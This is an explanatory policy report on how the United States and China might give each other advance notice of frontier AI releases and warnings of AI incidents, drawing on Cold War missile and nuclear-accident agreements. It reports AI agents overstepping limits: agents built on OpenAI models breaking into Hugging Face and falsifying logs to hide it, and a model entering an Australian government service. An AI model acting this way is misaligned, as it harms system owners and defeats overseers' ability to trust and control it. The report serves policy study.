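# Advance Notice and Incident Warnings for Frontier AI Between the United States and China

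## What a notification arrangement is

A notification arrangement is an understanding between states that each will tell the other, at a set time and in a set form, about certain events that could alarm or harm the other side. Nuclear powers have long given each other such notice of missile launches. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under an arrangement covering frontier AI, the United States and China, where the leading developers work, would tell each other about some of those developers' plans and some of what goes wrong.

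Pre-notification is notice to another state before a planned act, such as a training run, a dangerous test or a release. For example, a government might tell its rival that a company on its territory will release a model with dangerous cyber skills in ten days. Incident notification is a warning to another state after an accident, a theft, misuse or a loss of control has begun. Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside its authorised scope in ways its operators cannot promptly stop. For example, a government might warn its rival that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) has escaped from a test and entered the rival's networks.

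The two messages differ in what they require of the sender and how they help the recipient. Before a release, the sender has chosen the date and has time to draft the message, which reveals roughly how capable the model is and when the sender plans to release it. After an escape, the sender may not know what the agent has done or whether it is still running, and must also admit a failure. Ten days' notice of a release gives the recipient time to repair weak systems and alert its banks and hospitals. A warning about an agent already inside its networks tells its defenders what to look for and makes them less likely to mistake the intrusion for an attack ordered by the other government. A state could reasonably accept a duty to warn of incidents but refuse any duty to announce releases.

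### Hotlines, dialogues and limits

A notification arrangement combines a communication line between two governments with a prior agreement on which events call for a message. The agreement may require the parties to send one or only invite them to. Press reports often describe the channel that Washington and Beijing plan for AI incidents as a hotline, which is only the line and obliges neither government to call or answer. According to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which previews research at the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two aircraft near Hainan. Karson and Koh recommend a voluntary notification arrangement.

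A dialogue is a series of regularly scheduled talks, whereas a government sends a notice when a particular event occurs. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Officials could compare testing methods for years without either side learning that a particular model was about to be released.

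A limit forbids or caps an activity, while a duty of notice leaves the sender free to go ahead. Bessent has said that President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. That would be a limit, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it. Trump's announcement of "joint guardrails" on 20 November is harder to classify. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details, and the word could cover limits, notices or neither.

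Diplomats class hotlines, dialogues and notices as confidence-building measures, which make a rival's conduct easier to predict without limiting its forces or capabilities. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, used the term to describe the AI dialogue.

Information sharing needs more care, because people in the AI industry use the phrase in a narrower sense than diplomats do. A definition appears in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, presented in May 2026 at a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Forum separates three activities:

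- Information sharing is the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for learning and prevention. Examples are newly found ways around a model's safeguards, or signs that someone is trying to steal a model.
- Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It follows the incident within a defined window and runs one way, typically from company to regulator.
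- Incident response is the work of containing the incident and recovering from it. It happens in real time and involves the developer's own teams and the affected parties.

Incident notification between states is closest to reporting, but neither government regulates the other or can fine it for silence. Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" sounds too regulatory for a voluntary channel. Pre-notification doesn't fit the Forum's scheme, since a report comes too late and information sharing isn't tied to a particular event or deadline. The Forum also cautions against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the capacity to respond. This applies between states as well, because a warning does little to help a government that has nobody able to act on it.

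### The stages of a model's life

A training run is the computation that produces a model or develops it further. Developers measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so a theft of weights is an incident even if the thief has not yet used them.

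During and after training, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Governments already have some view of this stage. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models with their developers. In China, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), the lead AI regulator, oversees security assessments before deployment. Often the developer's own staff then use the model, for instance to write code, before outsiders have access. At public release, the company either lets customers send requests to a model on its own machines or publishes the weights, which it cannot later recall. The order of these stages is loose, since a developer may evaluate the same model several times and may keep training it after release.

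A government could give notice at any of these stages, and an earlier notice buys more time with less knowledge. For the period before a training run, Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company could disclose:

- the expected start and end dates of the run, and the expected compute in FLOP;
- a description of the training data, for example how far it includes biological sequences;
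- the capability the company expects, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- the location, ownership, power source and size of the computing cluster;
- the physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
- who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how long.

Compute, the amount of data and the duration of a training run are related in known ways to the resulting capability. An official who receives all of these figures can therefore check whether they are consistent, which is one advantage of this list. Belfield also argues that governments may overreact if they learn of a powerful model only from a company's announcement, and that testers can plan their work if they know when training will end.

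His proposal is about companies informing their home governments and, in part, the public. Not all of it applies to notices between rival governments. A spy or saboteur would want to know a cluster's location and security details, so I would not expect either government to share them.

Dates, compute and expected capability could be easier to share, but expected capability is a forecast. Belfield acknowledges that perfect prediction is impossible and that surprises happen during training, so even an honest notice may be wrong. The developer knows much more after a capability evaluation, but by then the release may be only days away.

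A duty to announce releases would miss much of what happens during training, testing and internal use. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. In June 2026 another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither exercise was a release, and the second affected a foreign government's computers.

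### The working parts

An arrangement of either kind needs six parts.

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fixes the event or threshold that obliges or invites a state to send a notice | Each side decides case by case, and the other can read nothing into silence |
| Domestic reporting | Brings news of the event from the company to its own government | The government cannot pass on what it does not know |
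| Message | Fixes which facts the sender gives, and in what terms | The recipient gets an alarm it cannot interpret |
| Channel | Carries the message quickly to people who can understand it | The warning reaches the wrong desk, or reaches the right one too late |
| Recipient's response | Settles who acknowledges the notice, asks questions and protects systems | The sender cannot tell whether anyone has acted, and the recipient may respond as if to an attack |
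| Checking | Lets the recipient test the notice for correctness and completeness | The recipient has only the sender's word |

Correctness is whether the statements in a notice are true, and completeness is whether the sender has given notice of every event it should have. Completeness is harder to establish because the recipient has to look for events it has heard nothing about.

If the Australian incident had involved a Chinese government site instead, whether Washington sent a warning would depend on the agreed trigger. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. By that standard, Washington would send a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or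 economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, in which case Washington could stay silent. It could also stay silent under Karson and Koh's definition of an AI incident, which requires a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response.

The specialists disagree about whether domestic reporting systems must come before the channel. Triolo says both governments would first need systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh concede that such systems are underdeveloped in both countries, but would start on the channel anyway because the systems may take too long to mature. A channel built first could still carry warnings about incidents that a government happens to learn of. But until companies had to report, a government's silence would be little evidence that no incident had occurred.

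One design may not serve both advance notices and incident warnings. The clearest reason is that they need channels of different speeds. The Defense Telephone Link between the two countries' militaries requires 48 hours' advance notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh. That delay would be tolerable for notice of a release ten days away, but it would make the link close to useless for warning of an agent already moving through a hospital's network. How a recipient can check a notice also differs. The recipient of a release notice can wait and see whether the model appears on the stated day, but to check a notice about a training run or an accident inside a company, it may have to fall back on national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence).

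### What exists between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to establish an incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported the White House's account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese wording side by side. Neither quoted passage mentions notice before a training run, a test or a release. Bessent has since spoken of a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, but as of 17 November EconoTimes could find no public information on who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should follow an alert. In the terms used above, the governments have publicly agreed on a channel and a general purpose, which is closer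 to a hotline than to a working notification arrangement. Action before release was still at the proposal stage. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggested that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session for 27 November. No published statement from before that session sets out a duty of advance notice.

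## How missile and nuclear notices work

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union put both kinds of notice into one short agreement, which diplomats call the Accidents Measures Agreement. The two countries were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons at the time, and both delegations worried that an accident or a misread signal could start a war. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* contains the full text.

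Article 4 requires each party to notify the other in advance of any planned missile launch that will extend beyond its territory in the other's direction. The article sets no minimum notice period and doesn't specify what the notice must contain.

Under Article 2, a party must warn the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 3 requires a party to warn the other if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with those systems, and war could follow. The Article 3 duty falls on whichever side detects the danger, even if it did not cause it. A similar AI rule would require a government that found a foreign AI agent in its networks to report it, even if the developer's own government did not yet know about it.

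Article 6 requires the two sides to send urgent messages mainly over the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but lets them send others by any means, including ordinary diplomatic channels.

### The 1988 launch agreement

The 1971 duty to give notice did not cover a Soviet missile that landed inside the Soviet Union or one that flew away from the United States. A 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required public notices that close an area to ships and aircraft, but these did not have to mention a missile. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* traces how the two countries closed these gaps. In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). Negotiators on both sides then wrote such a rule into the draft of START, a treaty to reduce these weapons.

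START was still unfinished in 1988. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988), the two sides' wording on launch notices was already very similar, so in mid-May Washington proposed a separate agreement. The foreign ministers signed it on 31 May.

Suppose the US Air Force plans to fire an unarmed ICBM from California towards the Marshall Islands on 10 June. The United States must notify Moscow of any ICBM or SLBM launch, whatever its direction, distance or purpose, so no official has to judge whether this particular test would cause alarm.

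Washington must send its notice at least 24 hours ahead, and the notice stays valid for four days, counted from the launch date it gives. If bad weather delays the test until 12 June, or the Air Force cancels it, Washington doesn't have to send Moscow another message. Russian officers therefore can't conclude much if the missile doesn't appear.

The message gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. The sender gives the coordinates of the impact area and decides its size. For a submarine launch, the sender identifies the launch area only as a quarter of an ocean or a body of water such as a sea or bay, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The agreement does not require the sender to state the type of missile, its payload or the reason for the test.

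The notice passes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices in Washington and Moscow that the governments agreed in 1987 to create. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol I to the Agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* lists the messages the centres must carry, beginning with launch notices under the 1971 agreement. The centres opened on 1 April 1988 with a special fax link. The American centre is inside the State Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In the 1990s the two sides replaced the fax with file transfer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*.

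Officers at the American centre translate incoming notices into English and handle inspection notices, weapons data and notices of major exercises, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, add that the two centres test the line every two hours, with a person at each end, and sometimes send messages that no treaty requires. Because the centres carry routine traffic, unlike a hotline kept for crises, their staff have constant evidence that the line works.

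Once the missile is in the air, Russia can check the notice. Infrared sensors on early-warning satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust soon after ignition. Ground radars pick up the missile when it rises above their horizon, and computers estimate where it will land. Russian officers can then compare the launch site, date and direction of flight with the notice. The same sensors would also reveal a launch that the United States had failed to announce. Both countries built these systems to warn of an attack, so using them to check notices adds almost nothing to their cost.

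Even a correct notice does not prove that a launch is harmless. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notices, reports that Russia notified Washington before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. Washington could still learn from that notice that the missile was not aimed at the United States.

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, also required the sender to name the missile type and give the other side access to telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight. Those provisions lapsed in December 2009. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, after Washington insisted on a new agreement that included China, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific* (2026) reports. The 1988 agreement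 has no expiry date, and either party must give twelve months' written notice to leave it.

Alberque and colleagues know of no disruption to the agreement since 1988. They infer from the lack of accusations that both sides have kept sending notices since New START expired. This evidence is thin because compliance information is largely confidential, although the two governments have complained openly about each other's conduct under other agreements. Russia said it kept sending launch notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The agreement seems to need much less goodwill than a treaty that limits weapons.

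### When notices failed

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia and other countries weeks before, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an attack with American submarine-launched missiles, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. It ended within minutes, once the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to retaliating.

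The 1988 agreement did not apply, because Norway was not a party and a research rocket is neither an ICBM nor an SLBM. A wider treaty might not have helped. Norway's notice was correct and early, but it never got from the Russian government office that received it to the people watching the radar. A notice about an AI model could fail in the same way if it reached a foreign ministry but not the engineers who protect hospitals and power grids.

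The Norwegian scare added to the pressure for a more ambitious system. In 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together and share what their early-warning systems detected. It never opened, as talks stalled over funding, liability, taxes and Russian objections to American missile defences. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted, whereas broad and intrusive systems have often failed. The 1988 and 2000 agreements support this conclusion, but two cases are too few to show how much the different outcomes were due to the agreements' design and how much to the dispute over missile defence.

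India and Pakistan are a more recent cautionary example. Since 2005 they have had an agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and they have several hotlines. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The agreement excludes cruise missiles, and India did not use its hotlines to alert Pakistan. It acknowledged the accident 48 hours later. Some Pakistani leaders still maintain that the launch was deliberate, according to Alberque and colleagues.

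Chernobyl is the best-known failure to warn of an accident. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away. Swedish officials asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet media briefly reported the accident. By then other governments had lost more than two days in which they could have tested food and advised people to stay indoors.

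Five months later, states meeting at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border and could matter for radiation safety in another country. The state responsible must immediately notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the countries at risk. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The state then sends more information as it becomes available, including the probable cause, the weather and measurements taken nearby. Each party names a contact point that other states can reach at any hour.

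China and the United States are both parties to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, so both already have a binding duty to report one kind of civilian accident. However, the convention leaves much to the judgement of the reporting country, which must decide whether a release of radioactive material could affect other countries. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

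### China's record

China accepted a binding duty of advance notice in an agreement with Russia in October 2009. Russia had asked for it, because most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or north-east, towards Russian territory. Alberque and colleagues set out the terms:

- Each side announces ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km if they fly roughly towards the other, and space launches in any direction.
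- The notice must arrive between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch, and a second message must follow within 48 hours after it.
- Both sides keep the notices confidential.
- Each side could withhold one missile notice during the first five years, and may now withhold two a year.

The last provision lets a state withhold notice of an especially sensitive test without breaking the agreement. The other side loses little information, because its satellites can still detect the launch. Under an AI arrangement with similar exemptions, the recipient would lose more, since it might have no other way to learn of an undisclosed training run or accident.

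The agreement was due to expire in December 2020. China's State Council (2020) announced that the two defence ministers had signed a ten-year extension that month. TASS reported that the Russian parliament had ratified the extension, which keeps the agreement in force until 16 December 2030. The extension took legal effect in December 2021, according to CGTN (2021).

China has no comparable agreement with the United States. It also has not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 political commitment under which more than 140 states have agreed to notify each other of missile and space launches. China does publish warnings that close areas of sea and air before many of its launches. These protect ships and aircraft, but China does not have to state in them what is about to happen.

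Alberque and colleagues suggest several reasons for Beijing's refusal. A notice might help American intelligence agencies prepare to watch a test. Regular notices would also draw attention to how many tests China conducts, which in 2021 was more than the rest of the world combined. And Beijing fears that safety arrangements would encourage the United States to take greater military risks near China. These are outsiders' readings of Chinese motives. The last reason would apply equally to AI if Chinese officials thought that a channel made American developers bolder.

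In 2014 the two defence ministries signed a voluntary *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2014). One annex covers briefings on defence policy papers and official speeches, and the other covers invitations to observe military exercises. Neither mentions missile launches. The parties may add annexes by mutual consent, and a later one, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, covers crisis notices over the Defense Telephone Link. The voluntary arrangement that Karson and Koh recommend for AI incidents would be closer to this memorandum than to the 1988 agreement, and its value would depend heavily on what the two sides later added to it.

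On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 km into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. It told the United States, Australia, France and New Zealand beforehand, according to Arms Control Today's *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*. Alberque and colleagues add Japan to the list, although Japan's government said it had received no notice. Bloomberg Law's *US Hails Early Notice of China ICBM Test to Avoid Miscalculation* (2024) reports that the Pentagon called the notice a step in the right direction and said it had been pressing China for more regular notices of missile and space launches.

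China did not build on that precedent in its next test. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a long-range missile into the South Pacific. New Zealand said China had informed Pacific nations about two hours earlier. Geo News' *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026) reports that Papua New Guinea's foreign minister learned of the test in a personal call from the Chinese ambassador. This time Japan confirmed that it had received notice, but accounts differ on whether Washington had. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific* (2026) states that Washington had no advance notice, while Hürriyet Daily News describes this as unclear.

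China's navy said it had informed "relevant countries", and no agreement with the United States required China to give notice. The State Department then urged China to accept regular notification of all launches of intercontinental range and all space launches. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (Ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) quotes the department's argument that the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council have already made such commitments. Under an agreement with Russia, China must give at least 24 hours' notice of a missile fired in Russia's direction, but it decides at each launch how much warning to give other countries.

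### Four conditions and how AI compares

Missile notices have worked best when the event was discrete, the state owned the missile, the other side could detect the launch independently, and the notice contained few secrets. These conditions make an agreement easier to operate, but they don't guarantee one. Chinese missile tests broadly meet all four, but the United States still receives no regular notice of them.

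A missile launch happens at one moment, and nobody can dispute afterwards whether it took place. The public release of an AI model is similar, since it has a date and users can see that the model is available. A training run is less clear-cut. A developer can pause it or restart it from a saved copy, so two governments could honestly disagree about when a run began and whether it was new. An AI incident may also have no clear start, because an agent can act for days before anyone notices. The 1986 convention deals with this difficulty by calling for a short first message followed by updates, a method that would suit AI incidents too.

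Governments know about missile tests in advance because their own armed forces carry them out. They don't automatically have the same knowledge of AI development, since private companies build most frontier models. But notice duties may not depend on state ownership. The 1986 convention covers accidents at facilities run by companies under a state's jurisdiction, and the China–Russia agreement covers space launches by third parties from either country's territory. Those duties work because companies need a licence to run a reactor or launch a rocket, which gives officials a legal right to information. The closest equivalent for AI is China's security assessment before public deployment, but officials would not necessarily learn about a training run or an internal test through it.

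AI meets the condition of independent detection least well. A rocket's exhaust is visible from space, and Chernobyl's fallout set off alarms in Sweden whether or not Moscow admitted the accident. Satellites may show a rival government a large data centre, but not which model its chips are training. If an agent escapes into foreign networks, the victims may notice an intrusion but be unable to tell who built the agent or whether somebody ordered the attack. The most useful AI notices are therefore also the hardest to check, because they concern events that the recipient could not discover alone.

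A launch notice reveals little that the other side's sensors would not show a day later, but secrecy still matters. The United States sent an aircraft to collect data on China's 2024 test. No public evidence shows that the notice prompted the flight, but Beijing is thought to fear this kind of surveillance. AI notices vary more in how sensitive their contents are. A release date is a commercial secret for only a few days. The size and purpose of a training run could show a rival how far ahead a developer is, and a full account of an incident might reveal a method of attack that still works. The 1988 agreement offers a partial remedy in its rule for submarines, under which the sender names an ocean quadrant but not the exact position. Similarly, an AI notice could give a range for training compute, or name the kind of system at risk without describing the method of attack. This would protect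 more of the sender's secrets but give the recipient less to act on.

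## Why a state would warn a rival about its AI

A government that warns its rival gives away information and may have to admit a failure, so it needs its own reasons to send a warning. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that self-interest is enough and that the two sides don't have to trust each other first. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders worry less about their own AI companies than about an American company rushing out a model it cannot control. If such a model caused chaos across China, it could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. That explains why Beijing would want to receive warnings. Beijing might send warnings only to keep receiving them, but in most of the arguments for notification, the sender also benefits directly.

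### An accident that looks like an attack

One argument supports incident warnings only. It has four premises:

1. AI agents sometimes break into foreign computer systems without orders.
2. The victim cannot tell from the intrusion itself whether somebody ordered it.
3. The victim may retaliate before it finds out.
4. A prompt message from the agent's home government would make the victim less likely to assume an attack.

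The Australian break-in supports the first premise. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University addressed the second in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026), saying that people would not know whether a model had gone wrong or somebody had acted deliberately. She thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous when two countries distrust each other.

The third premise has less support. Australia's prime minister responded to the break-in by phoning OpenAI's chief executive, but Australia is an American ally. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University consider a harder case, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network. The government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival was responsible, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for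 AI risks*.

CNN reported a near miss in which the US military prepared to seize a Chinese ship because of an AI error. A chatbot had helped write an American intelligence report that wrongly described the ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. US military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. An incident warning from Beijing would not have helped, because the error was Washington's own.

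The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way. He calls a hotline a step in the right direction in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The strongest objection is that a government that ordered the attack could send the same message. An article in Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its user intended. Notices can still be useful if some are lies, as long as honest governments send them more often than attackers do.

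### An invented example

The following case and all its numbers are invented. An AI-driven intrusion comes from the rival's territory, and the victim puts the chance that it is deliberate at 40%. The two countries have an incident channel. The victim believes that a prompt notice follows 80% of accidents and 20% of deliberate attacks. In 100 such intrusions, it would expect to see the following:

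| | Notice | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Deliberate attack | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

Of the 56 intrusions that come with a notice, 8 are deliberate, so a victim that receives a notice should lower its estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 40% to about 14%. Of the 44 that come without a notice, 32 are deliberate, so a victim that receives none should raise its estimate to about 73%.

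Expressed as odds, the victim's initial 40% estimate of an attack is 40 to 60, or 2/3. A notice multiplies these odds by the rate at which attackers send notices divided by the rate at which honest states do. This gives 2/3 × 20/80 = 1/6, which is again a chance of about 14%. If attackers sent cover notices after 80% of their attacks, the multiplier would be 1 and the victim's estimate would stay at 40%.

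Without a channel, nobody expects a notice, so silence leaves the victim's suspicion at 40%. With an established channel, a government that stays silent about an accident makes its rival more suspicious than if the channel had never existed. This gives governments a strong reason to report their accidents.

The same effect creates a danger. In 12 of the 100 cases, the home government says nothing about an accident, perhaps because it has not heard about it. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI's agents entered the Australian system in June but the company did not discover this until August, according to Channel 4 News. No federal law clearly requires American AI companies to report such incidents to the government, as 李 and 赫德林 note in *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*.

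Suppose governments learn of few incidents in time, so notices follow only 20% of accidents and 5% of attacks. A notice still lowers the victim's estimate of the chance of an attack to 14%, because notices are still four times as likely after an accident as after an attack. But silence now raises the estimate only to 44%. The victim should treat silence as a sign of guilt only to the extent that it believes the other government would have known about an accident. It can also use the channel to ask the other government about the incident.

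In practice neither government would know these rates, especially in the first incident. The example shows which way a notice should move the victim's estimate, but the size of the effect would depend on the channel's track record.

### Time to defend networks

A second argument for notice before release is that it gives the recipient time to protect its networks. This matters most for models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, since attackers can exploit any flaw that defenders have not yet fixed.

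A state can benefit from warning a rival because the damage from an AI incident may spread beyond the rival's borders. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites professors S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who compare the global effects of a cyberattack that shuts down much of China's manufacturing with those of the COVID pandemic. Washington therefore has an interest in protecting Chinese factories from criminals who use an American AI model.

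The case of Claude Mythos shows how far that interest goes in practice. On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and would not be released publicly. Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts this history, quotes Paul Triolo's description of Chinese access as "politically radioactive", and proposes keeping such access off the agenda.

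A serious objection is that knowing a model's release date is of little use without access to the model. A Chinese bank that knows a powerful model will appear in ten days still doesn't know which flaws the model will find. The bank could install overdue updates, disconnect old machines and put more staff on duty, but these steps would help only modestly. Beijing also learned about Mythos from Anthropic's public announcement, without a message from Washington. A government notice would add something only if it came before the public announcement or included more detail, such as the kinds of software most at risk.

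The argument is stronger for notices from China to the United States, because Chinese developers release the weights of almost all their models. Washington may have only the days before such a release to prepare while criminals still lack access to the model.

### Fear of a sudden leap

"Superpowers and AGI", a report by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, considers what the United States should do if China is the first to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. The options include sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack. The last and most dangerous option is to destroy the systems with missiles and bombs, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

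If officials think this way, a mistaken belief that the other side is about to leap ahead could start a war. Mistakes are likely because a rival's progress is hard to see. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), warn that as military power comes to depend on software, governments may find it harder to judge each other's strength, though they add that AI could also improve intelligence and make such judgements easier. Regular notices of training runs and test results would give each side facts in place of its worst guesses. This is an argument for advance notice, since an incident channel would not cover a project that was going well.

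But an accurate notice could also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. If one country really is about to gain a decisive lead, a notice tells its rival that time is short, and the details might help a saboteur. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general version of this problem, raised at a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley organised. Some participants were concerned that too much information carries risks even if it is accurate. States often hold back from escalation because they distrust their own intelligence about an adversary, and better sensors could expose submarines that a country relies on to deter a nuclear attack. The paper responds that accurate information generally favours stability.

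That reply describes a general tendency and does not settle what would happen if one state had a decisive lead. A notice can calm a rival only if the facts are less alarming than what the rival had feared. Missile notices largely avoid this problem because a single test seldom changes the balance of power. Advance notice of AI development would probably reassure a rival in ordinary times, when most training runs bring gradual progress, and would be least likely to do so in the crisis Stokes has in mind.

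### Criminals and stolen weights

The two governments also face dangers from people neither controls. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for talks on forms of misuse that neither side can contain alone. If a criminal gang stole a model's weights from an American company and ran them on servers in China, American police could not seize the servers, and Chinese police would have no reason to look for them until someone told them about the theft. Washington would gain from warning Beijing because the gang might attack American targets next.

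This argument mainly supports incident warnings, and governments have shown interest in them. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed proposals that included warnings about rogue AI actors anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, which cites Reuters. Washington had also suggested that AI companies in both countries share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to the Center for American Progress.

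Advance notice could help when a developer plans to publish model weights that criminals could use. MacCarthy and Schonander report that one evaluation found the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refuses requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Health and police authorities abroad would have reason to want a warning before a more capable model with the same weakness was released.

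However, the rival may want the stolen weights for itself. A warning could alert Chinese intelligence that thieves have a valuable American model, and Washington might suspect Beijing of the theft. American officials already accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one to copy its abilities. The sender could leave out where the weights are and how the thieves got them, but the argument for warning is strongest when both governments believe the criminals are acting for themselves.

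### Habits for later agreements

Small exchanges may also prepare the two governments for larger ones. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends a working group that begins with easy information sharing and builds up to technical and political cooperation. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue so that channels exist before a crisis.

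This argument could support either kind of notice, but release notices would build habits faster. Serious incidents should be rare, so an incident channel might sit unused for months, whereas developers release models often enough that notices would give officials regular practice. Release notices would be harder to negotiate, however, because governments find it easier to agree on emergencies than on disclosing their companies' plans.

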